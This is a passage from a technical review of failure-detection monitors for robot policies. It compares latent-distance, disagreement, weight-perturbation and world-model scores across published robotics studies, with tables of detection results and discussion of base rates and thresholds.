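| Cups | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stack T | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mixer | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Latent distance was clearly better than consistency only in the drawer task. It tended to detect policies that looped the same movement or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene. Consistency can miss these failures because the plans can still agree with one another. It did detect rapid, jerky motion, including in failures where the features stayed close to the training data. Both scores can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

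The kitchen result for π0.5 is less certain than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82. Only the noise vector varied between the three repetitions, so whether the score works at all can apparently depend on a random draw. An engineer without recorded failures has no obvious way to notice a bad draw.

### The choice of formula and the choice of features

Seligmann and colleagues also computed RND and logpZO on the same last-layer features, which separates the effect of the formula from that of the latent. Averaged over the six real tasks, the Mahalanobis distance, RND and logpZO scored 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90 for X-VLA, and 0.72, 0.73 and 0.76 for π0.5. Changing the formula moved the average by at most 0.04, while changing the policy moved it by at least 0.14. The formulas differed more on individual tasks. For X-VLA, logpZO scored 0.17 higher than the Mahalanobis distance on the cups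 and 0.19 lower on the T-shaped objects. The RND and logpZO figures come mostly from one training run each, so some of these differences may be chance.

The choice of features mattered much more, even with the policy and recordings unchanged. When RND used features from every refinement pass with fresh noise, its average for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Pooling all token positions into one mean and covariance lowered the Mahalanobis distance's average for X-VLA from 0.91 to 0.74.

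logpZO's lead in FAIL-Detect probably does not carry over to other policies. In FIPER's experiments it was barely ahead of RND, and on VLA features all three formulas averaged about the same. An engineer with limited time would gain more from testing several layers and pooling methods than from testing several density estimators.

### Base rates and rollout lengths

The gap between X-VLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus is partly due to their different failure rates, about 36% of rollouts for X-VLA and about 17% for π0.5. A detector that catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of successes with either policy would raise 288 correct alarms and 32 false ones in 1,000 X-VLA rollouts, a precision of 90%. In 1,000 π0.5 rollouts, it would raise 136 correct alarms and about 42 false ones, so its precision would drop to 77% because π0.5 fails less often.

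The reported gap is 23 points, and results on the real tasks suggest that differences in failure rate do not explain all of it. In the drawer task, the two policies failed about equally often, but latent distance scored 0.90 for X-VLA and 0.69 for π0.5. In the kitchen task, π0.5 failed more often, which should have raised its score, but latent distance scored 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.62 for π0.5.

This doesn't show that π0.5 has worse latents, because X-VLA had three cameras and π0.5 only two, and the policies produced different rollouts with different failures. Some scores that use no latents also did worse on π0.5 in the drawer task. Action-chunk entropy scored 0.89 on X-VLA and 0.31 on π0.5, and consistency scored 0.83 and 0.62. STAC did better on π0.5, at 0.72 compared with 0.18. Perhaps most of π0.5's drawer failures were harder to detect.

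The detection-time measure also depends on base rates, because it averages only over precisions from the failure rate up to 1. A score that never gives a useful alarm gets a detection time equal to the policy's success rate, as STAC did for X-VLA in the drawer task (0.71). Detection times for policies with different success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

Balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the failure rate, also varies by task for the same score. In Römer and colleagues' results, logpZO ranged from 0.55 when pushing the T to 0.92 when pushing the chair. PCA-KMeans was the most accurate method at stacking, with 0.75, but flagged every rollout with the chair. The chair figures come from 20 rollouts. Even among the three larger simulated sets, RND on the frozen encoder ranged from 0.55 to 0.70.

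Rollout length is a more awkward problem, because failed attempts run longer and this can make a monitor look better than it is. In Xu and colleagues' familiar square-nut task, completion took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. STAC with a constant threshold raised its alarms at step 352 on average. A timer set to 211 steps, three standard deviations above the mean, would have raised them much sooner without access to policy internals. With the same score but a threshold that varied over time, STAC raised its alarms at step 119 on average, and its weighted accuracy doubled from 0.38 to 0.76.

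Römer and colleagues tried to avoid this by summing scores over a sliding window instead of the whole rollout. But they chose each method's window by its results on the test tasks. Entropy did best with 45 steps and PCA-KMeans with 40, while rollouts lasted at most 38 steps with the T and 22 with the chair, so in those tasks the window still covered every step so far. Length probably explains only part of the result, because both methods used time-varying thresholds, which compare the sum with successful rollouts at the same step, and because entropy's alarms with the T came on average 31% of the way through the rollout.

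Seligmann and colleagues handled this better on their real robot. They let every episode run to the time limit, even after a success, so successes and failures had the same length. A smaller advantage may remain, because their policies return to a home position after finishing and stay there, while a failing robot often keeps trying, which gives its score more chances to reach a high value.

### What labelled failures add

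*SAFE* trains a small network, called a probe, on last-layer VLA features from both successful and failed rollouts. It compares the probe with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance baselines, both on tasks from the probe's training set and on unseen tasks. The probe gave the best results overall.

Unlike a distance score, a probe learns from labelled failures which features predict failure. In the constructed example with variances of 100 and 1, the action depended only on the first feature, but the Mahalanobis distance reacted more strongly to the second. A probe would learn to weight the first feature and ignore the second. When a probe outperforms a distance score on the same features, the encoder has kept information about failure that the distance score used badly.

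The test on unseen tasks matters most because, on familiar tasks, a probe may learn only what failure looks like with one particular mug or drawer. Success on unseen tasks suggests that some signs of failure are common to many tasks. The shared-encoder argument still applies to a probe, though, and collecting the labels requires letting the robot fail, which the density scores were meant to avoid.

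### Latent distance as the only monitor

In the recorded rollouts, latent distance usually separates failures from successes better than chance, so the policies' latents carry some information about failure. Complete feature collapse is therefore unlikely in most of the failures in these studies.

However, some of that information may reach the latent only once the failure has begun. In Xu and colleagues' examples, logpZO crosses its threshold as the nut slips from the gripper, or as both arms drop a hammer. An operator can use such an alarm to stop the robot, but the alarm may be a response to the dropped hammer rather than to whatever caused the drop. An evaluation that uses rollout-level labels counts the detection as correct in both cases.

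Seligmann and colleagues tested a monitor that uses no camera images. They trained a recurrent network to predict the arm's position and gripper state from past positions and commands, and used its error as a score. On the real tasks, this monitor averaged 0.71 for π0.5, about the same as latent distance at 0.72. For X-VLA, latent distance did better, at 0.91 against 0.85.

Setting a threshold makes the differences between tasks much larger. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated each threshold on 20 successful rollouts at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The conformal rule rounds 21 × 0.95 up to 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, and one unusual success can set it too high for failures to exceed. For X-VLA, latent distance flagged 96% of failures in the drawer task and all of them in the kitchen task. It flagged only 7% in the blocks task, although its area under the curve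 there was a respectable 0.83. For π0.5, it flagged 61% in the drawer task, 3% in the blocks task and 1% in the kitchen task.

Adding action consistency raised the share of failures detected from 7% to 52% for the X-VLA blocks and from 1% to 89% for the π0.5 kitchen. Almost all of the extra detections came from consistency. Raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold can also increase false alarms. Two scores, each limited to a 5% false-alarm rate, can together reach 10%, while FIPER's rule of requiring both stays within 5%. In the π0.5 drawer task, latent distance raised no alarm on 88% of successes, compared with 67% for the combination.

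The successful rollouts did not show which monitors would miss failures. Latent distance raised no alarm on 93% of successes in the X-VLA drawer task, where it caught nearly every failure, and on 95% in the π0.5 kitchen, where it caught almost none. Testing a density score therefore requires recorded failures, even though the score can be trained without them. Twenty failures would be enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 96% from one that catches 7%, at least for the kinds of failure in the recordings.

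## Disagreement between models and dropout variance

A score computed from the policy's own latent can miss what that latent misrepresents. A possible remedy is to compute the action with a second model and raise an alarm when the two actions differ. This helps only if the second model is right when the policy fails, or at least wrong in a different way.

### The error that models share

Suppose K models choose actions a₁ to a_K, their average is ā, and the correct action is a*. Then

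(1/K) Σ (a_k − a*)² = (ā − a*)² + (1/K) Σ (a_k − ā)².

The left side is the models' average squared error. A monitor can compute the last term, which is the models' disagreement, but not (ā − a*)², the squared error of the average action, because a* is unknown.

In the earlier example with five models and a plate moved by 15 centimetres, three models choose the old spot and two choose the new one. Their average squared error is 135, of which 54 is disagreement. If all five choose the old spot, the error rises to 225 and the disagreement falls to zero.

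Separately trained policies can make the same errors because they usually learn from the same demonstrations and have the same architecture, and VLAs often start from the same pretrained weights too. If the plate never moved in the demonstrations, a policy that memorised its position fits them as well as one that looks for the plate. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier findings that ensemble members often converge to similar functions.

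### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers had faced this problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which people separately write several programs from one specification and a system compares the outputs. In the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The case for this design depends on separately written programs failing independently.

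*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

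The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99.03% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if failures were independent. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 tests.

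About half the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers at limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

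The count of joint failures overstates how many errors a comparison would miss. Each program produced 241 values per test, so two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong outputs. The researchers also warn that they studied only one application, and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless. Some of the technique's proponents criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

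Two policies trained on the same recordings have more in common than two students who read the same specification, so we also need evidence that the policies are independent.

### Two action heads on one encoder

Adding a second head to a policy takes less compute than other ways of getting a second action to compare. *Making two action heads agree* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that plan each motion twice, once as joint angles and once as gripper positions. The two heads share an encoder, but the networks that generate their actions share no weights. The method uses the arm's geometry to convert the joint angles into gripper positions, and the score is the average distance between the two plans in millimetres.

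This distance can be large when nothing is wrong, because one head may plan to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. On LIBERO-Plus, such harmless differences added 1.57 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The distance was still the best failure signal that Sun and colleagues evaluated there, over a fixed horizon of 100 steps.

In a preregistered test, both heads received the same token, a symbol meant to make them choose the same route. The token did not meet the preset false-alarm criterion, and its effect on detection was inconclusive across three random seeds. One reason for these results is that the heads had almost nothing to coordinate.

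To measure this, the researchers compare how often the heads choose different routes with how often they would do so by chance. If the heads independently go left with probabilities q and p, they differ with probability

B = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

Coordination is B minus the observed rate of difference. Two heads that each go left half the time and always match have B = 0.5 and a coordination of 0.5. Two heads that always go left also never differ, but their B and coordination are both zero. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean that both heads almost always take one particular route. On LIBERO-Plus, the upper limit on coordination was about 0.0055, and a stricter rule for classifying routes reduced it to zero. If both heads had the same route probabilities, 0.0055 would mean that each chose the rarer route about once in 360 samples.

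The shared-encoder argument applies to this design, as it does to any set of heads on one encoder. The distance did carry information about failures on LIBERO-Plus, so the encoder's output must have contained some of that information.

### Dropout after ordinary training

Dropout can vary the encoder as well as the head without a second set of weights. But it suits networks trained with dropout, and Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that this limits its use on VLAs pretrained without dropout.

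If an engineer turns on dropout only after training, the actions may scatter even on familiar inputs, and the spread then reflects the effect of dropping units more than a lack of data. Suppose a network computes an output of 1 from two units that both have the value 1, using weights of 100 and −99. Under the variance formula for a linear head, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.111 × (100² + 99²), or about 2,200, and a standard deviation of about 47. Training with dropout would discourage such weights because the scatter would raise the loss, but ordinary training has no such penalty.

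An engineer could fine-tune the VLA with dropout instead, but this would change the policy as well as the monitor.

Dropout was more practical for the much smaller networks used in earlier driving research. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared it with ensembles in the Udacity driving simulator. Both methods warned of many failures several seconds in advance and did better than monitors based on autoencoders or attention maps. Even small ensembles caught most failures without false alarms. Training an ensemble of small driving networks also takes far less compute than training an ensemble of VLAs.

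### Random changes to the weights of π0.5

Lee and Har replace dropout with small random changes to the pretrained weights. For a weight matrix W with d inputs, an altered copy uses

W′ = W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are random Gaussian matrices with 64 columns each. The change therefore has a rank of at most 64. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

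One uncertainty score compares the original π0.5 policy with four copies whose weights are randomly changed in every layer of the vision-language part except the first. The action expert is unchanged. All five policies predict an action chunk from the same starting noise, so only the weights can make the chunks differ. The score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over all action values and the five latest predictions. Each copy keeps its random changes for the whole rollout, and the robot executes only the original policy's actions.

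Like dropout inside the encoder, these changes may separate two scenes that share a latent. But all five models remain close to the same trained weights, so they can easily rely on the same shortcut.

Lee and Har tested the method on 12 LIBERO-PRO suites, which combine four groups of tasks with three kinds of change: moving objects, altering the surroundings, and altering an object's colour, texture or size. They ran 500 rollouts per suite, or 6,000 in total. The column for each kind of change gives the average AUROC over its four suites.

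| Score | Moved objects | Altered surroundings | Altered objects | All 12 suites | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.866 | 0.760 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.814 | 0.712 |
| RND | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.736 | 0.630 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.625 | 0.568 |

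The variance of sampled actions is the closest comparison to weight perturbation because it uses the same formula but varies the starting noise instead of the weights. Perturbation had a higher AUROC in all 12 suites.

Its lead over action-chunk entropy is less convincing. Each method had the highest AUROC in five suites, and most of the difference in their averages comes from one suite, in which objects from the LIBERO-Object tasks had moved. Without that suite, the averages are 0.886 and 0.880. Entropy needs only one set of weights, so an engineer might reasonably prefer it.

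Perturbation also did worst on that suite, with an AUROC of 0.640. The policy succeeded in only 21% of its rollouts there. Entropy scored 0.428 and sampled actions 0.484, both slightly worse than chance. A plausible explanation is that the policy reached confidently for the objects' old positions and the altered copies mostly did the same.

Perturbation can also detect when a policy relies on a memorised position. In one rollout from another suite, π0.5 picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be, as in the moved-plate example. The disagreement crossed its threshold before the robot failed. In that suite, perturbation had an AUROC of 0.961, but sampled actions were almost as good, at 0.943.

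PCA-KMeans had an AUROC of 0.362 in one of the suites with altered objects, so failures usually scored as more familiar than successes. This is more surprising because each rollout's score was its maximum over time, and failed rollouts tend to last longer, which gives them more chances to reach a high score. One possible cause is that a stalled robot keeps seeing a familiar scene near its starting position, while a successful one moves through later stages that vary more. Reversing the score would raise this AUROC to 0.638 but lower the method's best result from 0.948 to 0.052.

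The comparison may understate how well latent scores can perform. Both RND and PCA-KMeans used last-layer features averaged over the action chunk, and Seligmann and colleagues found that how a monitor combines such features can matter more than the monitor's formula.

### Choosing the strength of the change

Perturbation needs no further training, but Lee and Har chose its strength, σ, using labelled failures. They tried several values on unaltered LIBERO tasks and kept the one with the highest AUROC. The best σ was 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT.

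They chose σ again for a real robot, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box. On 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, the best σ was 0.1, with an AUROC of 0.750. At 0.3, half the value that worked in simulation, the AUROC was 0.400, so the simulation value would probably have been useless for detecting failures on the real robot.

The final test used an unfamiliar black cup and had 30 successes and 20 failures. RND had the highest AUROC at 0.948, followed by perturbation at 0.862, PCA-KMeans at 0.822, sampled actions at 0.803 and entropy at 0.716. With only 50 rollouts, perturbation's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

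Every test rollout used the new black cup, so RND could not have separated failures from successes by the cup's colour alone. With a threshold set on green-cup rollouts, RND had a balanced accuracy of 0.908, which means that it did not flag most black-cup successes. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one task in one constrained setting.

### Fine-tuned copies of one base policy

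*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with FIPER, uses a more separate second model. It fine-tunes one pretrained VLA several times on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently each time. The resulting ensemble members share their architecture, starting weights and demonstrations, but after fine-tuning each has its own weights and processes the images with its own backbone.

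Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), applies to policies that turn random noise into actions by flow matching. At each stage s, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, the network outputs a velocity, the direction in which to change the unfinished action. For two ideal models with velocities u₁ and u₂, the researchers prove that the difference between their action distributions is

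D = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. E is an average over the unfinished actions that the first model produces. In practice, VFD adds up the weighted differences at a few stages. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9, so late differences count most.

VFD does not count a choice between equally good routes as disagreement. Suppose two identical models each pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. Actions sampled independently from them will disagree half the time. But VFD gives both models the same unfinished action, and because the models are identical, they predict the same velocity from it and the score is zero.

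The researchers tested pairs of models on a simulated pushing task, on LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit, in the background. VFD reached balanced accuracies of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.73. Its average of 0.72 was eight percentage points above that of logpZO, the next best method.

VFD's lead comes entirely from fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm on 81% of successes, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND. If these percentages are averages over the same three settings, VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. At the thresholds used, the second model helped by reducing false alarms on harmless novelty, though a different threshold would change the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

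### What each degree of separation adds

Römer and colleagues also tried less compute-intensive substitutes for the second model on the 152 rollouts from the real arm, 67 of which failed. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of the deployed policy and measured VFD between the original and the noisy version.

| Compared with the deployed policy | Balanced accuracy | Added time per prediction |
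|---|---|---|
| Noise in the action expert only | at most 0.62 | about 14 ms |
| Noise in the backbone and the action expert | 0.68 | 29 ms |
| One fine-tuned copy, short calculation | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One fine-tuned copy, standard calculation | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Three fine-tuned copies, standard calculation | 0.78 | 251 ms |

The short calculation compares one sampled action chunk at one stage, as the noisy versions do, whereas the standard calculation compares eight chunks at four stages.

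Varying the backbone as well as the action expert raised the accuracy by at least six points. This fits the shared-encoder argument, since noise in the action expert can't restore information that the backbone has lost. Replacing the noisy backbone with a separately fine-tuned one, which takes nearly the same compute to run, added only two points. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about four points, so the two-point gain could be due to chance. The researchers picked the noise levels from a grid, apparently by their accuracy on these same rollouts, which would favour the noisy versions. Two further copies added five points over a single copy, though they shared pretraining and demonstrations.

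None of these comparisons includes a density score on the deployed policy's latent, which would show whether a second policy is needed at all. Keller and colleagues tested such a score against VFD on SmolVLA, a small VLA. Their score compares the current latent z with stored training latents Z:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

Here k measures similarity and falls from 1 to 0 with distance, K holds the similarities among the training latents, and λ is a small constant. With one training latent and λ = 0.001, u is 0.001 at that latent and 0.75 where the similarity is one half. The researchers computed one version of u from the vision-language backbone and another from the action expert.

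Across ten LIBERO tasks, higher scores were associated with lower success to a similar degree for all three methods, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the backbone, 0.75 for the action expert and 0.75 for VFD. Counting each task's demonstrations gave 0.82. This test therefore mostly measures whether a score reflects which tasks the demonstrations cover, and that doesn't require independent errors.

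The backbone score and VFD ranked starting situations within a task quite differently (rank correlation about 0.26), so they might catch different failures. On the standard scenes, however, neither predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the backbone score and 0.55 for VFD. The AUROC for the action expert was 0.61. After ten rounds of extra training, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same starting situation, so even a perfect score could not have predicted every result.

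Keller and colleagues also altered the starting scenes. When they moved the target object by 10 centimetres, VFD distinguished the altered scenes from the originals with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the backbone and 0.82 for the action expert. This change is close to the moved-plate case, where a second policy should be most useful, yet scores from the single policy's latent separated the scenes better. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 centimetres, VFD's AUROC was only 0.62, while a score computed from the raw position readings reached 1.00. Both policies may make little use of those readings, in which case an error in them would hardly make the policies disagree.

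Many of the other alterations did cause failures. Across a set of them, the AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.76 for the backbone, 0.79 for the action expert and 0.75 for VFD. On this evidence, using a second policy with the same architecture and demonstrations predicts failures no better than using a good score on one policy's latent.

The study computed these scores on starting scenes, before the policy moved, so it doesn't show which failures each method would miss during a rollout. Suppose a latent score and a disagreement score each miss 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of failures, but if they miss the same ones, both miss 30%. None of these VLA studies reports that overlap. To measure it, researchers would run both scores on the same recorded rollouts at the same false-alarm rate and count the failures that neither detects. They would also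 need a second policy with different pretraining and demonstrations, because the members of every VLA ensemble tested here shared both.

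## Reconstruction residuals and world-model prediction error

The correct action isn't known while a robot is running, so a monitor that compares policies can measure only how much they disagree. Predictions of images or latents are easier to check because the camera soon records what actually happened. The monitor computes the difference between prediction and observation, called the residual, and treats a large one as a warning. Whether the residual reveals anything the policy missed depends on what the model predicts and whether it uses the policy's encoder or a separate one.

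### Three residuals and the shared encoder

Researchers use "reconstruction error" and "prediction error" for at least three quantities. Two of them measure how badly a decoder rebuilds its target, which is the camera image for the pixel residual and a feature vector φ(o) for the feature residual. The prediction error of a world model W compares the next latent with a forecast made from the present latent and the action:

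e = ‖z_{t+1} − W(z_t, a_t)‖².

The shared-encoder argument applies to a feature residual if φ is the policy's encoder and the decoder reads only the policy's latent, but not to the pixel residual, which uses the image itself. The argument also applies to the prediction error if the latents come from the policy's encoder, since two rollouts with the same latents and actions then have the same errors at every step. SIRIUS is an example because it trains its policy and world model in one shared latent space, according to *ContactGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for the moment before a robot touches an object. Check-VLA, described in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), instead checks action chunks against a separately trained, frozen world model.

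A separate encoder still doesn't guarantee a warning, because prediction error responds more to unexpected changes than to unfamiliar scenes. Suppose someone moves the plate by 15 centimetres before the robot starts, and a world model with its own accurate encoder monitors the rollout. The model receives an image of the plate in its new place and, if it generalises well, predicts that the plate will still be there in the next frame. Its error stays near zero while the arm carries the bowl to the old spot. If someone moves the plate during the rollout instead, the error jumps and then falls again.

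### Autoencoders in a driving simulator

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested an early monitor of this kind, SelfOracle, in the Udacity driving simulator. One network steers the car, and a separate autoencoder, trained on sunny drives, reconstructs each camera frame. SelfOracle averages the pixel reconstruction error over recent frames and sets its alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. In one example, the fitted distribution had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.065 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

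The evaluation used 72 simulations of three driving networks on three tracks, with added darkness, rain, snow or fog. The best version, a variational autoencoder, warned of 77% of crashes and departures from the road at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 4.6% in sunny conditions but rose to 12% in altered ones, where only 28% of alarms preceded a failure. A convolutional autoencoder caught 4% of failures and a recurrent network 10%, although their AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.92 were close to the best version's 0.92. Their scores ranked failures fairly well, but most failures scored below the fitted thresholds.

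Darkness and fog alter the whole image, which suits a score that averages over pixels. Grewal and colleagues later compared SelfOracle, which two of them had helped develop, with ensembles on a wider set of 265 failures. The table shows the results averaged over warning times of one to three seconds.

| Cause of failure | Caught by SelfOracle | Caught by an ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and severe weather | 95% | 100% |
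| Milder weather | 84% | 92% |
| Faulty driving network, sunny weather | 57% | 95% |

In the last row, SelfOracle's share was 82% one second before the failure but only 41% three seconds before. A faulty network can steer off a sunny road while the images still look familiar, and an autoencoder separate from the driving network cannot detect the fault itself. The ensemble could not detect the fault directly either, because it apparently consisted of networks without the fault scoring the recorded images. It may have done better because a car slightly off course needs different steering even when the image has hardly changed.

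### Cosmos and the gauge readings

World models were meant to improve on this by predicting what comes next instead of reconstructing the current observation. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, applied one to a four-legged robot that reads gauges in an office and an industrial site. A reading fails if something blocks the gauge or the camera views it from a bad angle. The OOD cases are glare, shadows and blur. A person operated the robot, so the study tests whether the scores flag bad views, not whether they flag a learned policy's errors.

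The researchers used the frozen tokenizer from NVIDIA's Cosmos video models, which compresses images into latents and can reconstruct them. They trained two small world models to predict the next latent, one on 14 videos of successes and the other on 14 videos of failures. Each model scores every pair of frames in a video, and the highest score becomes the video's score. The success model's threshold is a chosen quantile of its scores on 45 successful calibration videos, and the failure model's threshold is set the same way on 37 failed ones. The system labels a video a success if only the failure model's score exceeds its threshold, a known failure if only the success model's does, and OOD if both do.

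The test set had 45 successes, 37 failures and 53 OOD videos of about ten seconds each. At the 90% quantile, three of the seven scores gave these results:

| Score | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | OOD videos recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 41 of 45 | 34 of 37 | 48 of 53 |
| Reconstruction error | 18 of 45 | 18 of 37 | 26 of 53 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90% | 90% | 100% |

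Ho and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance, which looks like the best-performing score, tended to overfit the calibration set. Estimating a covariance matrix in many dimensions from few videos can make almost any new video look distant, including one of a success. A detector with that defect would flag every OOD video because it was new, regardless of glare or blur.

At quantiles of 90%, 95% and 100%, the reported recognition rates for the distance were exactly 90%, 95% and 100% for both successes and failures. But 90% of 45 videos is 40.5, and 90% of 37 is 33.3, so these rates cannot come from counting videos in the test set as described, and may just restate the quantiles. Regularising the covariance reduced the instability, but it also reduced the separation between normal and OOD videos.

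Reconstruction error was among the worst scores. Ho and colleagues attribute this to Cosmos having been trained to reconstruct images, so that it rebuilt even failure videos well. The score still carried some signal, since 53% of OOD videos exceeded the success model's threshold, when about 10% of successes should. The researchers also report that stronger compression helped, which would fit their explanation, but the evidence is mixed. At the 90% quantile, with half the resolution in each direction, reconstruction error correctly classified one more success and one more failure but two fewer OOD videos.

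Even latent prediction error was sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from the 90% to the 95% quantile reduced the number of recognised OOD videos from 48 to 41 and the number of recognised successes from 41 to 34. All the videos came from two sites within one month, so these results provide little evidence about a third site.

### Uncertainty about the next latent

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) also uses the frozen Cosmos tokenizer, but its world model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the next latent. The model takes in a history of images from both grippers, the robot's joint readings and its actions. Its output gives two scores, the average standard deviation (the model's uncertainty) and the prediction error. The uncertainty score does not depend on the next image, so it can rise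 before anything has gone wrong but cannot detect that the outcome differed from the prediction.

The main test used recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, again with a person in control. Most failures were dropped cables. The model was trained on 83 normal runs. The test used nine failures and 14 other normal runs, which were repeatedly split in half for calibration and evaluation. Uncertainty caught 95.1% of the failures, logpZO 91.3%, prediction error 87.5% and the pixel residual of a separately trained autoencoder 45.8%. With only nine failures, each one accounts for 11 percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The autoencoder caught about four fewer failures than the others, a gap that is less likely to be chance. It judged each state alone, and an empty gripper is also normal between attempts.

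In one recording, uncertainty rose as the robot tried to pull out a cable that was already plugged in, before the robot dropped it. Uncertainty returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of view. The monitor uses the highest value over the run, so the alarm would remain on, but a monitor switched on after the drop would detect nothing unusual.

Ward and colleagues also tested a learned policy in simulation on pushing a T-shaped block into place. Uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs when they changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. Lower friction doesn't show in a single image, so no score computed on individual frames could detect it before the block moved differently. A history of images and actions can show that a push moved the block too far.

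### Failures in simulated and real surgical tasks

A larger test with learned policies reached almost the opposite conclusion about uncertainty. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) present FoMo-FD in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They tested it on picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and on pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt with a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. The evaluation included 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. Of the failures, 90 occurred naturally, and they induced the rest, for example by making the needle slip or freezing the camera image.

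The world model receives the last four latents and the next four commanded actions, and learns the distribution of the latent four steps later. Like logpZO, FoMo-FD runs a flow from the observed latent to noise and uses the squared length of the result as its score. This backward flow is also conditioned on the history and actions, so each latent's score depends on what came before it.

The table compares the cable study with the surgical study's wrist camera.

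| Score | Cables: failures caught | Cables: false alarms | Surgery: failures caught | Surgery: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| World-model prediction error | 88% | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| logpZO | 91% | 13% | 62% | 3% |
| Backward flow (FoMo-FD) | not tested | not tested | 96% | 3% |

Stricter thresholds explain only part of the drop. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms per task, uncertainty detected only 7% of surgical failures and prediction error 29%. The comparison with Ward and colleagues isn't exact, because Huang and colleagues measured uncertainty as the spread of 16 sampled futures, while Ward and colleagues' model output its standard deviations directly. The failures also differed. Uncertainty can rise during an odd manoeuvre that leads to a dropped cable, but a sudden needle slip has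 no such warning sign. In the wrist view, uncertainty detected none of the 20 needle slips, while the backward flow detected all of them.

Prediction error and the backward flow use the same world model and the same latents, so the gap between 20% and 96% comes from the scoring formula. Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction error penalises normal variation. Suppose the two features from the earlier example, with variances of 100 and 1, now vary around the forecast. An abnormal shift of 3 in the second feature adds 9 to the squared error, which is hard to notice when that error averages 101 for normal outcomes. For Gaussian outcomes, the backward flow divides each deviation by its normal spread, so the same shift adds 9 to a score that averages 2.

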